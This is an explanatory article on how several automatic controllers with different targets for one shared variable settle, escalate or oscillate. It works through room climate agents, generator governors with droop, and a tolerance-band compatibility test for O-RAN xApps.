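# Stable states produced by AI agents with conflicting targets for one shared variable

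## Feedback, targets and equilibrium

When several controllers with different targets act on one quantity, it can settle at a value that none of them is aiming for. The simplest case is a heated room shared by two climate agents, which are programs that can each heat or cool the air. Agent 1 has a target of 20 degrees and agent 2 has a target of 24. Without them, the room would stay at 10 degrees. Both agents run all day and read the same thermometer, but neither has any information about the other.

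The room temperature usually settles between the two targets, at a point that nobody chose and that depends on how strongly each agent reacts. Agent 1 keeps cooling the room and agent 2 keeps heating it. The same thing can happen wherever several automatic agents can change one quantity, such as a bandwidth allocation on a network. Explaining it requires some terms from control engineering and one idea from game theory.

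### The feedback loop

A climate agent on its own works in a loop: it measures the temperature, compares the reading with its target, and heats or cools according to the difference. Its next reading includes the effect of that action, and this return path is the feedback. A heater on a timer has no feedback, so it gives off the same heat on a mild day as on a freezing one. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary from the companion site to Åström and Murray's control textbook, describes the loop as sensing, computation and actuation. It defines feedback more broadly, as two or more systems connected so that each influences the other. By that definition, the room and one agent already form a feedback system, and a second agent adds another loop through the same air.

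Once the air has had time to respond, the room's temperature is x = 10 + u1 + u2, where u1 and u2 are the two agents' contributions in degrees. Suppose agent 1 contributes 4 degrees of heating or cooling for each degree between the temperature and its target, and agent 2 contributes 5.

| Term | Meaning | In the room, when the thermometer reads 21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared variable | the quantity that several agents can all change | the temperature, x |
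| Target | the value at which an agent tries to hold the variable | 20 for agent 1, 24 for agent 2 |
| Error | the target minus the current value | −1 for agent 1, +3 for agent 2 |
| Output | what an agent does to the variable, with a sign for its direction | −4 (cooling) from agent 1, +15 (heating) from agent 2 |
| Gain | how much output an agent produces per unit of error | 4 for agent 1, 5 for agent 2 |
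| Disturbance | a change in the variable that comes from outside the agents | a draught from an open window |

Engineers often call the target a "setpoint" or "reference value". The word "disturbance" covers only influences from outside both agents, but agent 1 cannot make this distinction because it reads only the temperature. It therefore responds with the same amount of cooling whether a degree of warming comes from agent 2 or the afternoon sun.

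An agent of this simple kind misses its target even when it is the only one controlling the room. Agent 1 alone, with its gain of 4, holds the room at 18 degrees, where the error is 2, the output is 8, and 10 + 8 = 18. Because the output is proportional to the error, heating would stop if the air reached 20, and the room would cool again. FBSwiki makes the same point about proportional control in general and gives the standard remedy, integral action, which lets the output build up for as long as any error lasts and so removes the shortfall.

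The size of the shortfall depends on the gain. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) gives the relation for a loop at rest. In a simplified form for this room, where one unit of output changes the temperature by one degree, a gain of G holds the temperature at G/(1 + G) of the target plus 1/(1 + G) of its uncontrolled value. For agent 1, that is four fifths of 20 plus one fifth of 10, which is again 18 degrees. A gain of 9 would give 19 degrees, and a gain of 99 would give 19.9. Higher gain also reduces the effect of disturbances. If a cold night lowers the unheated room's temperature from 10 degrees to 5, the room controlled by agent 1 alone cools by only one degree, from 18 to 17, because the agent's heating rises from 8 to 12.

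The survey by Powers and colleagues is a work of psychology that applies this loop to nearly everything people do. The theory's own proponents wrote it and posted it online, so its larger claims about human behaviour need independent support. The algebra does not need that support because it is ordinary engineering, and it would hold for a thermostat even if the psychology were wrong.

### Three meanings of equilibrium

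With agent 2 back in the room, at 21 degrees agent 1 cools by 4 and agent 2 heats by 15. Their combined output is +11, and 10 + 11 = 21. The outputs keep the room at the temperature that produces them, so nothing changes. This is an **equilibrium**. FBSwiki's *Dynamic Behavior* defines an equilibrium point as a state in which a system stays forever if it starts there. The **settling value** is the value at which the variable comes to rest under the agents' combined outputs, here 21 degrees.

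The definition of equilibrium covers the whole system, including the agents, so a steady temperature alone does not show that the system is in equilibrium. If both agents use integral action, the temperature can stay constant between their targets while each agent keeps increasing its output because its error persists. Heating and cooling then rise together until one agent reaches its limit.

An equilibrium is **stable**, as the term is used here, if the variable returns to it after a disturbance. Suppose somebody briefly opens the door and the air drops to 20.5 degrees. Agent 1's cooling shrinks from 4 to 2, agent 2's heating grows from 15 to 17.5, and the room warms up again. If the air rises to 21.5 degrees instead, the room cools. Either way it returns to 21, provided the agents do not react too strongly to old readings. A pencil balanced on its tip is also in equilibrium, but it falls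 when pushed. FBSwiki uses a weaker definition of stability, which only requires that a system that starts near the equilibrium stays near it. If the system also converges on the equilibrium, as the room does, FBSwiki calls it "asymptotically stable".

Unlike a push, a lasting disturbance moves the equilibrium. On the cold night that took the unheated room to 5 degrees, the two agents would settle at 20.5 degrees and correct deviations from that value just as strongly.

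A **Nash equilibrium** is defined by choices and payoffs, and need not involve anything that moves or comes to rest. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined an equilibrium point for players who choose independently as a set of strategies in which no player can get a higher payoff by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. He proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one such point, if players may also choose at random with fixed probabilities. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, offer a check they call an announcement test: if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment, none would want to reconsider.

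Being a Nash equilibrium and being stable are easy to confuse, but a state can have either property without the other. Holt and Roth themselves list, as one reading of a Nash equilibrium, the potential stable point of a process in which people keep adjusting to one another. In one of Nash's own small examples, two players have two options each. Both earn 1 if both pick the first option, and otherwise both earn nothing. Picking the second option together is an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone still gets nothing, but Nash labels it an example of instability. The slightest chance that the other player will switch is reason enough to switch too.

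The room at 21 degrees is the reverse case, a stable equilibrium of the temperature that may not be a Nash equilibrium. Suppose agent 1's payoff depended only on how close the room was to 20. With agent 2's heating fixed at 15, agent 1 could cool by 5 instead of 4 and bring the room to exactly 20. It would gain by changing alone, so the settled state is not a Nash equilibrium of that game. If agent 1's payoff also fell as it cooled more, the settled state could be a Nash equilibrium. The temperature alone therefore isn't enough to tell whether it is one, because that depends on the payoffs.

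### A value that no agent intends

Here, an agent "intends" a value if that value is its target. The word implies nothing about a mind, so it can apply to a thermostat. Calling the settling value of 21 degrees unintended means that no agent has it as a target and that each agent's actions still help hold the variable there.

The room stays at 21 degrees only when both agents are running. With agent 1 off, it drifts up to about 21.7 degrees, and with agent 2 off, it falls to 18. People chose the targets and gains, so human decisions helped cause the result, but no person or program compared the room's temperature with 21 and acted on the difference. Someone measuring the temperature from outside the system could easily assume otherwise, because the room returns to 21 after every disturbance, much as it would under one competent controller.

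Powers and colleagues describe the same structure inside a person, where two higher-level systems with different goals send different targets to one lower-level control system. The lower system settles on a compromise, which leaves both higher systems with a lasting error. Powers and colleagues add that repairing the lower system would not help, because it is working properly. Trying to repair either of the room's climate agents would be a similar mistake. An engineer who tested one agent by itself would find no fault in it, because the problem is the conflict between the two targets.

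This equilibrium also wastes energy. A single heater could hold the room at 21 degrees with 11 degrees of heating. The two agents produce 15 degrees of heating and 4 degrees of cooling, so 4 degrees of each cancel out. The cancelled part is the **opposing effort**. Building regulators try to prevent this problem. In its guidance on construction codes, National Research Council Canada explains that one requirement is meant to make it less likely that controls will call for heating and cooling in the same space at the same time, which could use excessive energy.

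### Conditions that resemble it

Agents that share a system can fail in several other ways, and people use some of the names for these failures loosely. The conflict in the room differs from the others because the variable stays steady while the agents act and their outputs oppose each other.

Müller (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots*, defines a **deadlock** as a state in which a set of processes waits endlessly for resources that other processes in the same state occupy. For example, driverless vehicles in a warehouse are deadlocked when each waits for a stretch of track on which another is standing. Müller uses four conditions from Coffman and colleagues (1971): each task needs exclusive use of its resource, keeps what it has while it waits, cannot be forced to give it up, and belongs to a circle of tasks that are all waiting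 for one another. The climate agents never wait, and they do not meet the first condition because neither can lock the other out of the air.

**Livelock**, in which agents keep acting without making progress, comes closer. In Müller's example, two storage machines reach for the same shelf, detect a possible collision, back off and try again, endlessly. The climate agents also keep acting without reaching their targets. But the machines never reach a stable or productive state, whereas the room settles at a temperature much closer to both targets than the 10 degrees it would have without heating.

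Müller classifies **oscillation** as livelock when the repeating pattern blocks progress. Control engineers use the word for the path of the variable itself, whether or not any agent is failing at a task, and FBSwiki calls a solution that repeats with a fixed period a limit cycle. A single agent can produce oscillation. A thermostat on a slow radiator switches off when the air reaches the target, but the hot metal keeps warming the room past it. By the time the thermostat switches on again, the air is too cold and the radiator needs an hour to catch up. Two agents with different targets can also make the temperature oscillate if they respond late. The temperature then has an average but does not settle at any value.

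A **side effect** is a change in something that no agent was controlling. UC Davis' *Thermostat Wars*, a page on the university's facilities site, describes a building in which one zone has a low target. The air handler has to send cold air to every zone, and the others reheat that air to the temperatures they want. This raises the building's energy use, but no thermostat measures it or has a target for it, so none acts to reduce it. In the shared room, by contrast, both agents respond to every change in temperature. Side effects and conflicts over a shared variable often occur together, since climate agents working against each other in a room also raise an energy bill that neither monitors.

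**Overuse** can occur without any disagreement about direction. Ten boats fish one stock, every crew wants a larger catch, and the stock shrinks to a level that none of them wanted. The room also ends up in a state that neither agent wanted, but overuse is even more closely linked to game theory. Holt and Roth note that researchers have used the prisoner's dilemma to think about ecological degradation. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both cooperated than if both defected. Overuse differs from the room in that all the outputs have the same sign. Every boat reduces the stock, so no boat's fishing cancels another's, and a crew that stays in port leaves more fish in the sea. When agent 1 stops cooling the room, the temperature moves further from agent 1's target and closer to agent 2's.

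## Where a variable settles when two controllers want different values

With gains of 4 and 5, the two climate agents hold the room at 21 degrees. Other gains give other temperatures, and one short calculation covers them all. Let k1 and k2 be the gains, r1 and r2 the targets, and d the temperature the room would have with no agent running, which is 10 degrees unless a disturbance changes it. Each agent's output is its gain times its error:

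u1 = k1(r1 − x) and u2 = k2(r2 − x)

The temperature is d + u1 + u2. Putting the two outputs into that sum gives

x = d + k1r1 + k2r2 − (k1 + k2)x

The temperature appears on both sides because the agents react to a value that they help to produce. Moving the last term to the left and dividing gives the settling value, x*:

x* = (d + k1r1 + k2r2) / (1 + k1 + k2)

The room settles at a weighted average of the uncontrolled temperature, which has a weight of 1, and the two targets, each weighted by its agent's gain. The agent with the higher gain therefore pulls the room more strongly towards its target. If agent 1 has a gain of 30 and agent 2 a gain of 10, the room settles at about 20.7 degrees. If they swap gains, it settles at about 22.7.

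### What higher gain does to the outputs

Suppose both agents have a gain of 10. The formula gives x* = 450/21, or 21.43 degrees. Agent 1 is then 1.43 degrees above its target and cools with 14.3 units of output. Agent 2 is 2.57 degrees below its target and heats with 25.7 units. Together they produce 40 units of output, and the room is 11.4 degrees warmer than it would be without them.

With gains of 100, the room settles at 21.94 degrees and the outputs are about −194 and 206. Together the controllers produce 400 units of output for a net effect of 11.9 degrees. Raising the gains from 10 to 100 moves the temperature by half a degree and multiplies the total output by ten.

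When both agents have the same gain k and the room settles at a temperature x between their targets of 20 and 24 degrees, agent 2 heats by k(24 − x) and agent 1 cools by k(x − 20). These amounts add up to 4k whatever the value of x, so total output depends only on the gain and the gap between the targets. Raising the gain shrinks a single agent's error towards zero, but with two agents in conflict it brings the room closer to 22 degrees, where each still has an error of about 2 degrees.

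William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, made a similar point about people in 1973, warning that conflict becomes more violent and disabling as the quality of the control systems rises. The New Savanna blog post *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems* (2013) quotes the passage. The room example supports his warning, at least if quality means gain.

Two weak agents with different targets can push a variable in the same direction. With gains of 1, the room settles at 18 degrees, below both targets, which are four degrees apart. Agent 1 heats by 2 and agent 2 heats by 6. This contradicts Powers's argument in the same passage that the two systems' outputs must act in opposite directions because the systems can never both have zero error.

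The two agents start to oppose each other only when agent 2's gain is above 2.5, which is enough for it to hold the room above 20 degrees by itself. At exactly 2.5, agent 2 alone would hold the room at 20, and agent 1 would do nothing, whatever its own gain. So an owner who replaces a weak heating agent with a stronger one can start a conflict without changing either target.

### One controller in place of two

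At any temperature, the two outputs add up to k1r1 + k2r2 − (k1 + k2)x. A single controller would produce the same output if its gain were k1 + k2 and its target were the average of the two targets, weighted by gain. For two agents with gains of 10, this controller would have a gain of 20 and a target of 22 degrees, and it would hold the room at (10 + 20 × 22)/21, which is again 21.43 degrees.

The two arrangements also match before the temperature settles. For example, at 15 degrees agent 1 calls for 50 units of heating and agent 2 for 90, while the single controller calls for 140. The room warms and resists a draught in the same way under both arrangements. Only the effort differs, as it did at 21 degrees. The single controller needs 11.4 units of heating and no cooling.

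A **virtual controller** is the single controller that an outside observer would infer from the combined behaviour of several. Taylor's *Powers of Perceptual Control* (2023) describes how the sociologist Kent McClelland demonstrated the effect to perceptual control theory researchers at the 1993 annual meeting of the Control Systems Group. Two controllers with different targets acted on one variable, and neither could bring the variable to its own target. An experimenter who pushed on the variable would still have seen it resist as if one controller were holding it. This apparent controller's gain was the sum of the two gains, and its target lay between the two targets, at a point that depended on the gains. Taylor calls this a "Giant Virtual Controller" and extends it to any number of agents.

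Taylor describes his book as a work in progress, but the algebra above confirms his account for proportional agents. The algebra also extends to larger groups, since a third agent adds another gain to the total and another target to the average.

McClelland later applied the idea to society. His Grinnell College staff page, *Kent McClelland*, lists a 1994 article on social power and a 2004 article, "Collective Control of Perception: Constructing Order from Conflict". McClelland (2006), in *Understanding Collective Control Processes*, complained that sociologists often describe people as controlling things or one another but rarely ask how control works. McClelland (2014), in *Cycles of Conflict*, built a computer simulation of how conflicts between agents escalate.

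Two agents in conflict can hold a variable more steadily than either could alone. Taylor makes this point in the first volume of the same book, and it follows from the formula. If a cold night lowers d from 10 to 5, the room cools by about 0.24 degrees (5/21) with both agents running and about 0.45 degrees (5/11) with only one. Taylor adds that each controller produces more output than it would alone, which is true with gains of 10 but not in general. With gains of 10, agent 1 heats by 9.1 alone but cools by 14.3 when both run, while agent 2's heating rises from 12.7 to 25.7. With gains of 4 and 5, agent 1 heats by 8 alone but cools by only 4 when agent 2 is also running.

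Researchers disagree about whether to call the result control. Taylor counts it as "collective control". According to Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems*, such a variable can appear controlled when it isn't, and researchers need to distinguish these "virtual controlled variables" from variables that a group really does control. An observer who only disturbs the temperature can't tell them apart, because the response is the same in both cases.

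The dispute about the word reflects a real difference in how gain and target are related. In a single controller, they are separate settings, so an engineer can lower the gain without changing the target. In a virtual controller, the target depends on the agents' gains. Cutting agent 1's gain from 10 to 5 moves the virtual target from 22 degrees to about 22.7, even though neither agent's own target has changed.

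### Different readings and partly shared variables

Two agents can also conflict when their targets are the same. Suppose both target 22 degrees, but agent 1's thermometer reads two degrees too high and agent 2's reads two degrees too low. Agent 1 then starts cooling when the air passes 20, and agent 2 keeps heating until the air reaches 24. The room behaves as it did with targets of 20 and 24, but comparing the agents' settings would not reveal the cause.

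Taylor thinks such mismatches are normal, since two people hardly ever perceive a thing in exactly the same way. In his example, one person controls the sum of two quantities, x + y, and another controls 1.2x + 0.8y. Someone who tested the pair by disturbing the two quantities might conclude that they were controlling 1.1x + 0.9y, although neither person controls that combination.

Two agents' effects may overlap only partly, as when agent 1 controls one room, agent 2 controls the room next door, and some of each agent's heating or cooling leaks through the doorway. Both targets can then be reached at once, but the outputs required depend on the leak. If half of each agent's effect also reaches the other room, agent 1 has to heat by 4 units and agent 2 by 12. If nine tenths does, agent 1 has to cool by 13.7 units and agent 2 has to heat by 26.3. The required outputs grow without limit as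 the share that leaks approaches 100%.

*Conflict and Control* (Marken, 1992), a message to a mailing list, reports a small test of such near-conflicts. A person used a mouse to hold a cursor at one point on a screen while continuously changing disturbances pushed it away. Marken varied how much the effects of the mouse's horizontal and vertical movements overlapped, which changed how close the two parts of the task were to being incompatible. The person's control got worse as they came closer to incompatibility. A simulation of two independent control systems made almost the same mouse movements as the person. Without disturbances, both the person and the simulation brought the cursor to its target.

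The message describes a weekend's work and gives no error figures, so it is weak evidence about people. The simulation is more useful because the same two high-gain systems controlled almost perfectly when their tasks were compatible and badly when they were nearly incompatible. Poor control alone therefore does not prove that a controller is faulty, and good control in calm conditions does not prove that two controllers are compatible.

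### Outputs that accumulate

Integral agents, whose outputs build up for as long as an error lasts, can't come to rest between their targets as proportional agents do. Suppose each agent in the shared room changes its output by one degree per hour for each degree of error. Writing u1′ and u2′ for the rates of change,

u1′ = 20 − x and u2′ = 24 − x

Both outputs start at zero, with the room at 10 degrees. The combined output changes at the sum of the two rates, 44 − 2x, which is zero only at 22 degrees, so the temperature approaches 22. After t hours it is 22 − 12e^(−2t), and after three hours it is within a tenth of a degree of 22.

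Subtracting the first equation from the second gives u2′ − u1′ = 4. The temperature cancels, so the gap between the outputs grows by four degrees every hour, even if the room temperature is steady.

| Hours since the start | Temperature | Output of agent 1 | Output of agent 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 22.0 | −6 | 18 |
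| 12 | 22.0 | −18 | 30 |
| 24 | 22.0 | −42 | 54 |

Both agents heat at first because the room is colder than either target. Agent 1 begins to reduce its heating when the air passes 20 degrees, and after about three hours it starts to cool the room. From then on, each agent adds two degrees of output an hour to cancel what the other has added.

No real heater or cooler can keep increasing its output forever. An agent reaches **saturation** when its output hits its limit, and with integral agents this determines where the room's temperature settles. The controllers in McClelland's demonstration were integral controllers. According to Taylor, their conflict would escalate until one reached its maximum output, after which the other would control the variable as though the weaker one were absent. The virtual controller appeared only while the conflict was escalating. Similarly, the room stays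 near the virtual target of 22 only until one agent saturates.

Suppose each agent can heat or cool by up to 30 degrees. After 12 hours, agent 2 reaches its heating limit, while agent 1 is cooling by 18 degrees. The air is at 22 degrees, still above agent 1's target, so agent 1 keeps increasing its cooling, and agent 2 can't add more heat to offset it. The temperature falls to agent 1's target of 20 degrees, and agent 1 then holds its cooling at 20 degrees.

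Agent 1 prevails even though the limits were equal, because agent 2 reaches its limit first. Agent 2 has to supply the heat that raises the room from 10 degrees and also cancel agent 1's cooling.

A larger heater reverses the result. If agent 2 can heat by up to 50 while agent 1 can still cool by only 30, agent 1 saturates first, after 18 hours. Agent 2 is then heating by 42, and the two more degrees of output it needs to bring the room to 24 are within its limit.

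If agent 2's limit is 43, both agents end up at their limits and the room stays at 10 − 30 + 43 = 23 degrees, one degree short of agent 2's target.

| Limit of agent 1 | Limit of agent 2 | First to saturate | Final outputs | Settling value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 30 | agent 2, after 12 hours | −20 and 30 | 20 |
| 30 | 50 | agent 1, after 18 hours | −30 and 44 | 24 |
| 30 | 43 | agent 1, after 18 hours | −30 and 43 | 23 |

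While agent 1's limit is 30, the room ends at agent 1's target of 20 degrees if agent 2's limit is 40 or less, and at agent 2's target of 24 if it is 44 or more. Four degrees of extra heating capacity are therefore enough to move the room from one agent's target to the other's. The gains don't affect these final temperatures, only the temperature during the escalation and how long the escalation lasts.

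Taylor's description fits the temperatures in the first two rows of the table, but the losing agent is still running, which reduces how much warming the winner can offset. Alone, agent 1 would hold the room at 20 degrees with 10 units of heating. On a hot day it could turn that heating off and then cool by up to 30 units, offsetting 40 degrees of warming. With agent 2 heating at full power, agent 1 is already cooling by 20 units and can offset only 10 more degrees. A heatwave that added 15 degrees would raise the room to 24 degrees, where agent 2 would start to cut its heating.

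In the third row, by contrast, neither agent controls the temperature. If a draught lowers d by one degree, the room cools by a full degree, from 23 to 22. Agent 1's error is still negative and agent 2's is still positive, so both stay at their limits. The temperature can drift anywhere between 20 and 24 without either agent changing its output. It behaves as it would if the agents had a tolerance band, a range in which they do not act, but both are running at full power.

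All three cases assume that an agent stops accumulating error when its output reaches its limit. Without that safeguard, the running total keeps growing while the output stays at the limit. When the error changes sign, the controller may need hours to reduce the total before its output changes. Engineers call this windup, and it would slow the response to the heatwave.

### Readings that arrive late

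The settling-value formula gives a temperature at which the room can hold steady. Whether the room reaches that temperature depends on how quickly the agents receive their readings and how abruptly they respond.

Suppose the agents are proportional again, but each sets its output from the previous reading, and the room responds fully before the next one. Each new temperature is then

new x = d + k1r1 + k2r2 − (k1 + k2) × old x

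If the old temperature was one degree above the settling value, the new one is k1 + k2 degrees below it, and the next is (k1 + k2)² degrees above it. These swings die away only if the gains add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the temperature keeps alternating between the same two values. If they add up to more than 1, each swing is bigger than the one before.

For example, suppose two agents each have a gain of 0.6. Agent 1 alone takes the room from 10 degrees to 16, then to 12.4, 14.6 and 13.3, and the temperature eventually settles at 13.75. With agent 2 alone, it settles at 15.25 in the same way. Both agents are stable, but the gain is too low for either to get near its target.

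Their gains add up to 1.2. The room could in principle rest at about 16.5 degrees, but it never settles there. From a start of 10 degrees, the next readings are 24.4, 7.1, 27.9 and 3.0, with each swing 20 per cent larger than the last. In practice the swings would stop growing when the agents reached their output limits, but the room would keep alternating between hot and cold.

The difference between the targets does not affect this, because the condition depends only on the gains. The swings would grow just as fast if both agents had a target of 20. Testing each agent separately would again reveal no fault, and this time comparing their targets would not help either. Adding agents one at a time can also easily create the problem. Ten agents with gains of 0.1 are already at the edge of instability, although each is very weak.

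This is why the gains of 10 and 100 used earlier need agents that adjust gradually. An agent can calculate the output its rule gives, then move only a fraction a of the way there before taking the next reading. The swings then die away if a(1 + k1 + k2) is less than 2. This limits a to about 9.5 per cent with two gains of 10, and to about 1 per cent with two gains of 100.

An agent with a gain of 10 can take larger steps when it runs alone, up to about 18 per cent. Steps of 15 per cent are therefore stable when either agent runs alone but unstable when both run. Gradual adjustment permits much higher gains, but the agents must still adjust slowly enough for the sum of their gains, and an agent with no information about the others can't calculate that sum.

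### Generators on one electrical network

Power engineers have long dealt with a version of this problem. In a generator set, an engine turns a generator, and a governor adjusts the engine's fuel to regulate its speed. The speed determines the frequency of the alternating current, for example 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). When several sets feed the same network, the electrical connection forces them all to run at the same frequency. The frequency is then a shared variable, and each governor has a target for it.

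Olson (2010), in *Paralleling Dissimilar Generators*, a technical paper from the manufacturer Cummins, describes two ways to set a governor. An "isochronous" governor holds the same speed at every load. A governor with "droop" lets the speed fall by a fixed percentage as the load on its generator rises from zero to maximum.

Isochronous control works well for one generator. The governor holds exactly the same speed at every load by changing the fuel until no error remains, so it acts like an integral agent. Two such governors with no link between them can therefore behave like the integral climate agents. Suppose two generators can each deliver 1,000 kilowatts (kW), and small calibration errors have left one with a target of 60.0 Hz and the other with 60.1 Hz. The frequency settles between the two targets, so the governor with the higher target keeps adding fuel while the other keeps cutting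 it.

With a total load of 1,200 kW, the set with the higher target takes on more of the load until it reaches its limit of 1,000 kW. The other set supplies the remaining 200 kW and holds the frequency at 60.0 Hz. With a load of 700 kW, the output of the set with the lower target falls to zero first, and the other set carries the whole load at 60.1 Hz. The idle generator is still connected and can start to draw power from the network, which turns it like a motor. Olson warns that this reverse power can damage generator sets.

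Giving both governors exactly the same target would not be enough. At 60.0 Hz neither would have an error, whether the sets carried 600 kW each or one carried 1,000 kW and the other 200 kW. The frequency contains no information about how to divide the load, and the slightest difference between the two speed sensors would start the drift again. According to Olson, generators on a shared network can't keep their outputs equal using only the network's speed and voltage.

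Droop solves this by making each governor's speed target depend on its own load. Olson defines the amount of droop as

droop in per cent = 100 × (frequency at no load − frequency at full load) / frequency at full load

Droop is usually set between 3 and 5 per cent. With a droop of 4 per cent, a generator that runs at 60 Hz under full load runs at 62.4 Hz with no load. Suppose both 1,000 kW generators have this setting and the total load is 1,000 kW. If one takes 600 kW, its speed target drops below the other's, so its governor cuts fuel and the other's adds some. With the frequency as the only signal between them, they settle at 500 kW each and the network runs at 61.2 Hz.

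The same setting divides the load between machines of different sizes in proportion to their capacity. A 1,000 kW machine and a 500 kW machine sharing a 900 kW load each run at 60 per cent of capacity, or 600 kW and 300 kW.

Olson requires the generators to have the same no-load frequency and the same droop, which is the fall in frequency as load rises. If both run at 63 Hz with no load, but one slows to 61 Hz at full load and the other to 60 Hz, the first takes 600 kW of a 1,000 kW load and the second takes 400 kW. The generator with less droop always carries more. *Active Power Division Between Alternators* (2016), a Southern Illinois University lecture for students, covers both equal and unequal droop.

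Small errors in the no-load frequency matter much less with droop than without it. If the two 4 per cent sets disagree by 0.2 Hz, one carries about 83 kW more than the other, and the difference stays constant. The sets can still work against each other to some extent. When the network has no load, the set with the higher setting delivers about 42 kW, all of which drives the other set. Olson describes the equivalent fault for voltage, where a generator with the lower no-load voltage receives reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing useful work.

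The drawback of droop is that the frequency changes with the load. Olson considers this a particular problem for emergency supplies, whose load can vary a lot. His alternative is isochronous load sharing, in which the governors exchange signals. Each control calculates its own generator's load as a percentage, compares it with the percentage for the whole system, and adjusts the fuel until the two match. All the sets can then hold a constant speed, because a separate signal controls how they divide the load. Olson recommends using controls of one make and type because manufacturers use incompatible digital signals, though Cummins sells such controls and so has a commercial interest in this advice.

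He also describes a mixed arrangement of three 1,000 kW generator sets, one of which is incompatible with the other two. The matching pair share the changing load and hold the network at 60 Hz. The third uses droop, with its speed setting chosen so that it delivers 500 kW at that frequency. Because the pair keep the frequency constant, the third governor's error stays constant too, so its set keeps delivering 500 kW without interfering with the pair's control of the frequency.

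Droop would also stop the integral climate agents from escalating. Suppose each agent lowers its target by 0.1 degrees for every degree by which it heats, and raises it by 0.1 for every degree by which it cools. It then stops adjusting when its output is ten times the difference between its original target and the temperature. A proportional agent with a gain of 10 would produce the same output, so the room settles at 21.43 degrees with outputs of −14.3 and 25.7.

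These outputs still work against each other. The generators had the same no-load setting, so droop only had to divide a load between them. The climate agents' original targets, however, are four degrees apart. Increasing the droop to 0.4 degrees per degree of output would stop the agents from working against each other, because it would lower each agent's effective gain to 2.5. The room would settle at 20 degrees, with agent 1 idle and agent 2 four degrees short of its original target.

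## Tolerance bands: when different targets can both be met

Many thermostats don't switch the heating on or off until the temperature has moved some distance from the target, to avoid frequent switching. The range in which an agent does not act is its **tolerance band**, or "deadband" in engineering. An agent with a target of 20 degrees and a tolerance of 3 leaves its output unchanged while the air is between 17 and 23. Two agents with different targets can sometimes both be satisfied if they have tolerance bands, but never if they are proportional or integral agents, which have no such range.

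Suppose both climate agents have a tolerance of 3 degrees, so agent 1 accepts 17 to 23 degrees and agent 2 accepts 21 to 27. Each agent changes its output by one degree whenever a reading falls outside its band, to bring the air back toward the band. The room starts at 10 degrees with both outputs at zero, so both agents add heat. When the air reaches 18 degrees, agent 1 holds its output at 4. Agent 2 keeps raising its output until the air reaches 21, then holds its output at 7. The room stays at 10 + 4 + 7 = 21 degrees, and neither agent is cooling it.

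Neither agent has reached its target, but both are within tolerance. The final temperature also depends on the starting temperature. If the room had started too hot, the agents would have stopped at 23 degrees, the highest temperature both accept.

### The compatibility test

Zolghadr, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflict and Compatibility Conditions for Agents in AI-RAN*, call agents compatible if at least one state satisfies all of them at once. For two agents and one variable, this gives a short test. Let r1 be the lower target, r2 the higher one, and δ1 and δ2 the tolerances. The bands overlap if the bottom of agent 2's band is no higher than the top of agent 1's:

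r2 − δ2 ≤ r1 + δ1

Moving the targets to one side gives

r2 − r1 ≤ δ1 + δ2

Two agents are therefore compatible when their targets differ by no more than the sum of their tolerances. The climate agents' targets are 4 degrees apart, so tolerances of 2 degrees each are just enough, and 22 degrees is the only temperature both accept. Tolerances of 0.5 and 3.5 degrees are also enough, so a strict agent can be compatible with a lenient one. When both agents have tolerance δ, the width of the shared range is 2δ minus the distance between the targets. Tolerances of 3 degrees each therefore give a shared range 2 degrees wide.

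With tolerances of 1 degree, the test fails. Agent 1 accepts 19 to 21 degrees and agent 2 accepts 23 to 25. From a cold start, the room warms to 22 degrees, where agent 1 lowers its output by a degree at each reading and agent 2 raises its output by a degree. The temperature stays at 22 while the outputs move apart, as they do with integral agents.

Passing the test does not always prevent this escalation. Suppose the tolerances are 3 again, so the two agents are compatible, and the room has settled at 21 degrees with outputs of 4 and 7. The afternoon sun adds 5 degrees. At 26 degrees agent 2 is still within its band, so only agent 1 responds, cutting its output to 1. At night the room falls to 18 degrees, which is within agent 1's band, so only agent 2 responds, raising its output to 10. The next day and night leave the outputs at −2 and 13. Agent 1 makes every downward correction and agent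 2 every upward one, so their outputs move another 6 degrees apart with each sunny day and the night after it. This cannot happen if both agents adjust one common setting, because each correction then replaces the last.

### Why checking pairs is enough

Suppose a third agent with a target of 20 and a tolerance of 2 joins the room. The three bands are now 17 to 23, 21 to 27 and 18 to 22. A temperature satisfies all three agents if it is no lower than the highest lower edge and no higher than the lowest upper edge. The highest lower edge is 21, from agent 2, and the lowest upper edge is 22, from agent 3. Those two bands overlap, so every temperature from 21 to 22 lies in all three.

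The same argument works for any number of agents. If every pair of bands overlaps, the band with the highest lower edge must overlap the band with the lowest upper edge (they may be the same band), and every agent accepts the range between those two edges. Zolghadr and colleagues identify this as the one-dimensional case of Helly's theorem, a geometric result on when convex sets share a point.

For ten agents there are 45 pairs to check. An operator could find the shared range faster by comparing the bands' edges directly, but the pairwise test also shows which agents are incompatible. If the third agent's target were 18, its band would run from 16 to 20, and the test would fail only for agents 2 and 3.

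The argument works only if each band is an unbroken range. Suppose one agent accepts 17 to 21, another accepts 20 to 24, and a third accepts either 17 to 19 or 22 to 24. Each pair has temperatures in common, but no temperature suits all three.

When agents watch several variables, such as temperature and humidity, Zolghadr and colleagues apply the test to each variable separately. This is valid as long as an agent's band for one variable does not depend on the value of another. If an agent tolerated warmer air only when the air was dry, every pair could pass the test even though the group as a whole failed. Zolghadr and colleagues leave such linked objectives to future work.

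### Separate programs on one mobile network

Zolghadr and colleagues developed the test for mobile phone networks. A phone exchanges data with a base station, which divides limited radio capacity among the phones in its area, or cell. The base stations and their control equipment make up the radio access network (RAN). Open RAN, or O-RAN, is a design that lets such networks combine equipment and software from different suppliers. Operators can install control programs called xApps, each with its own job, such as saving energy or balancing the load between cells. According to *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (Adamczyk and Kliks, 2023), these programs work in control loops that last between 10 milliseconds and one second.

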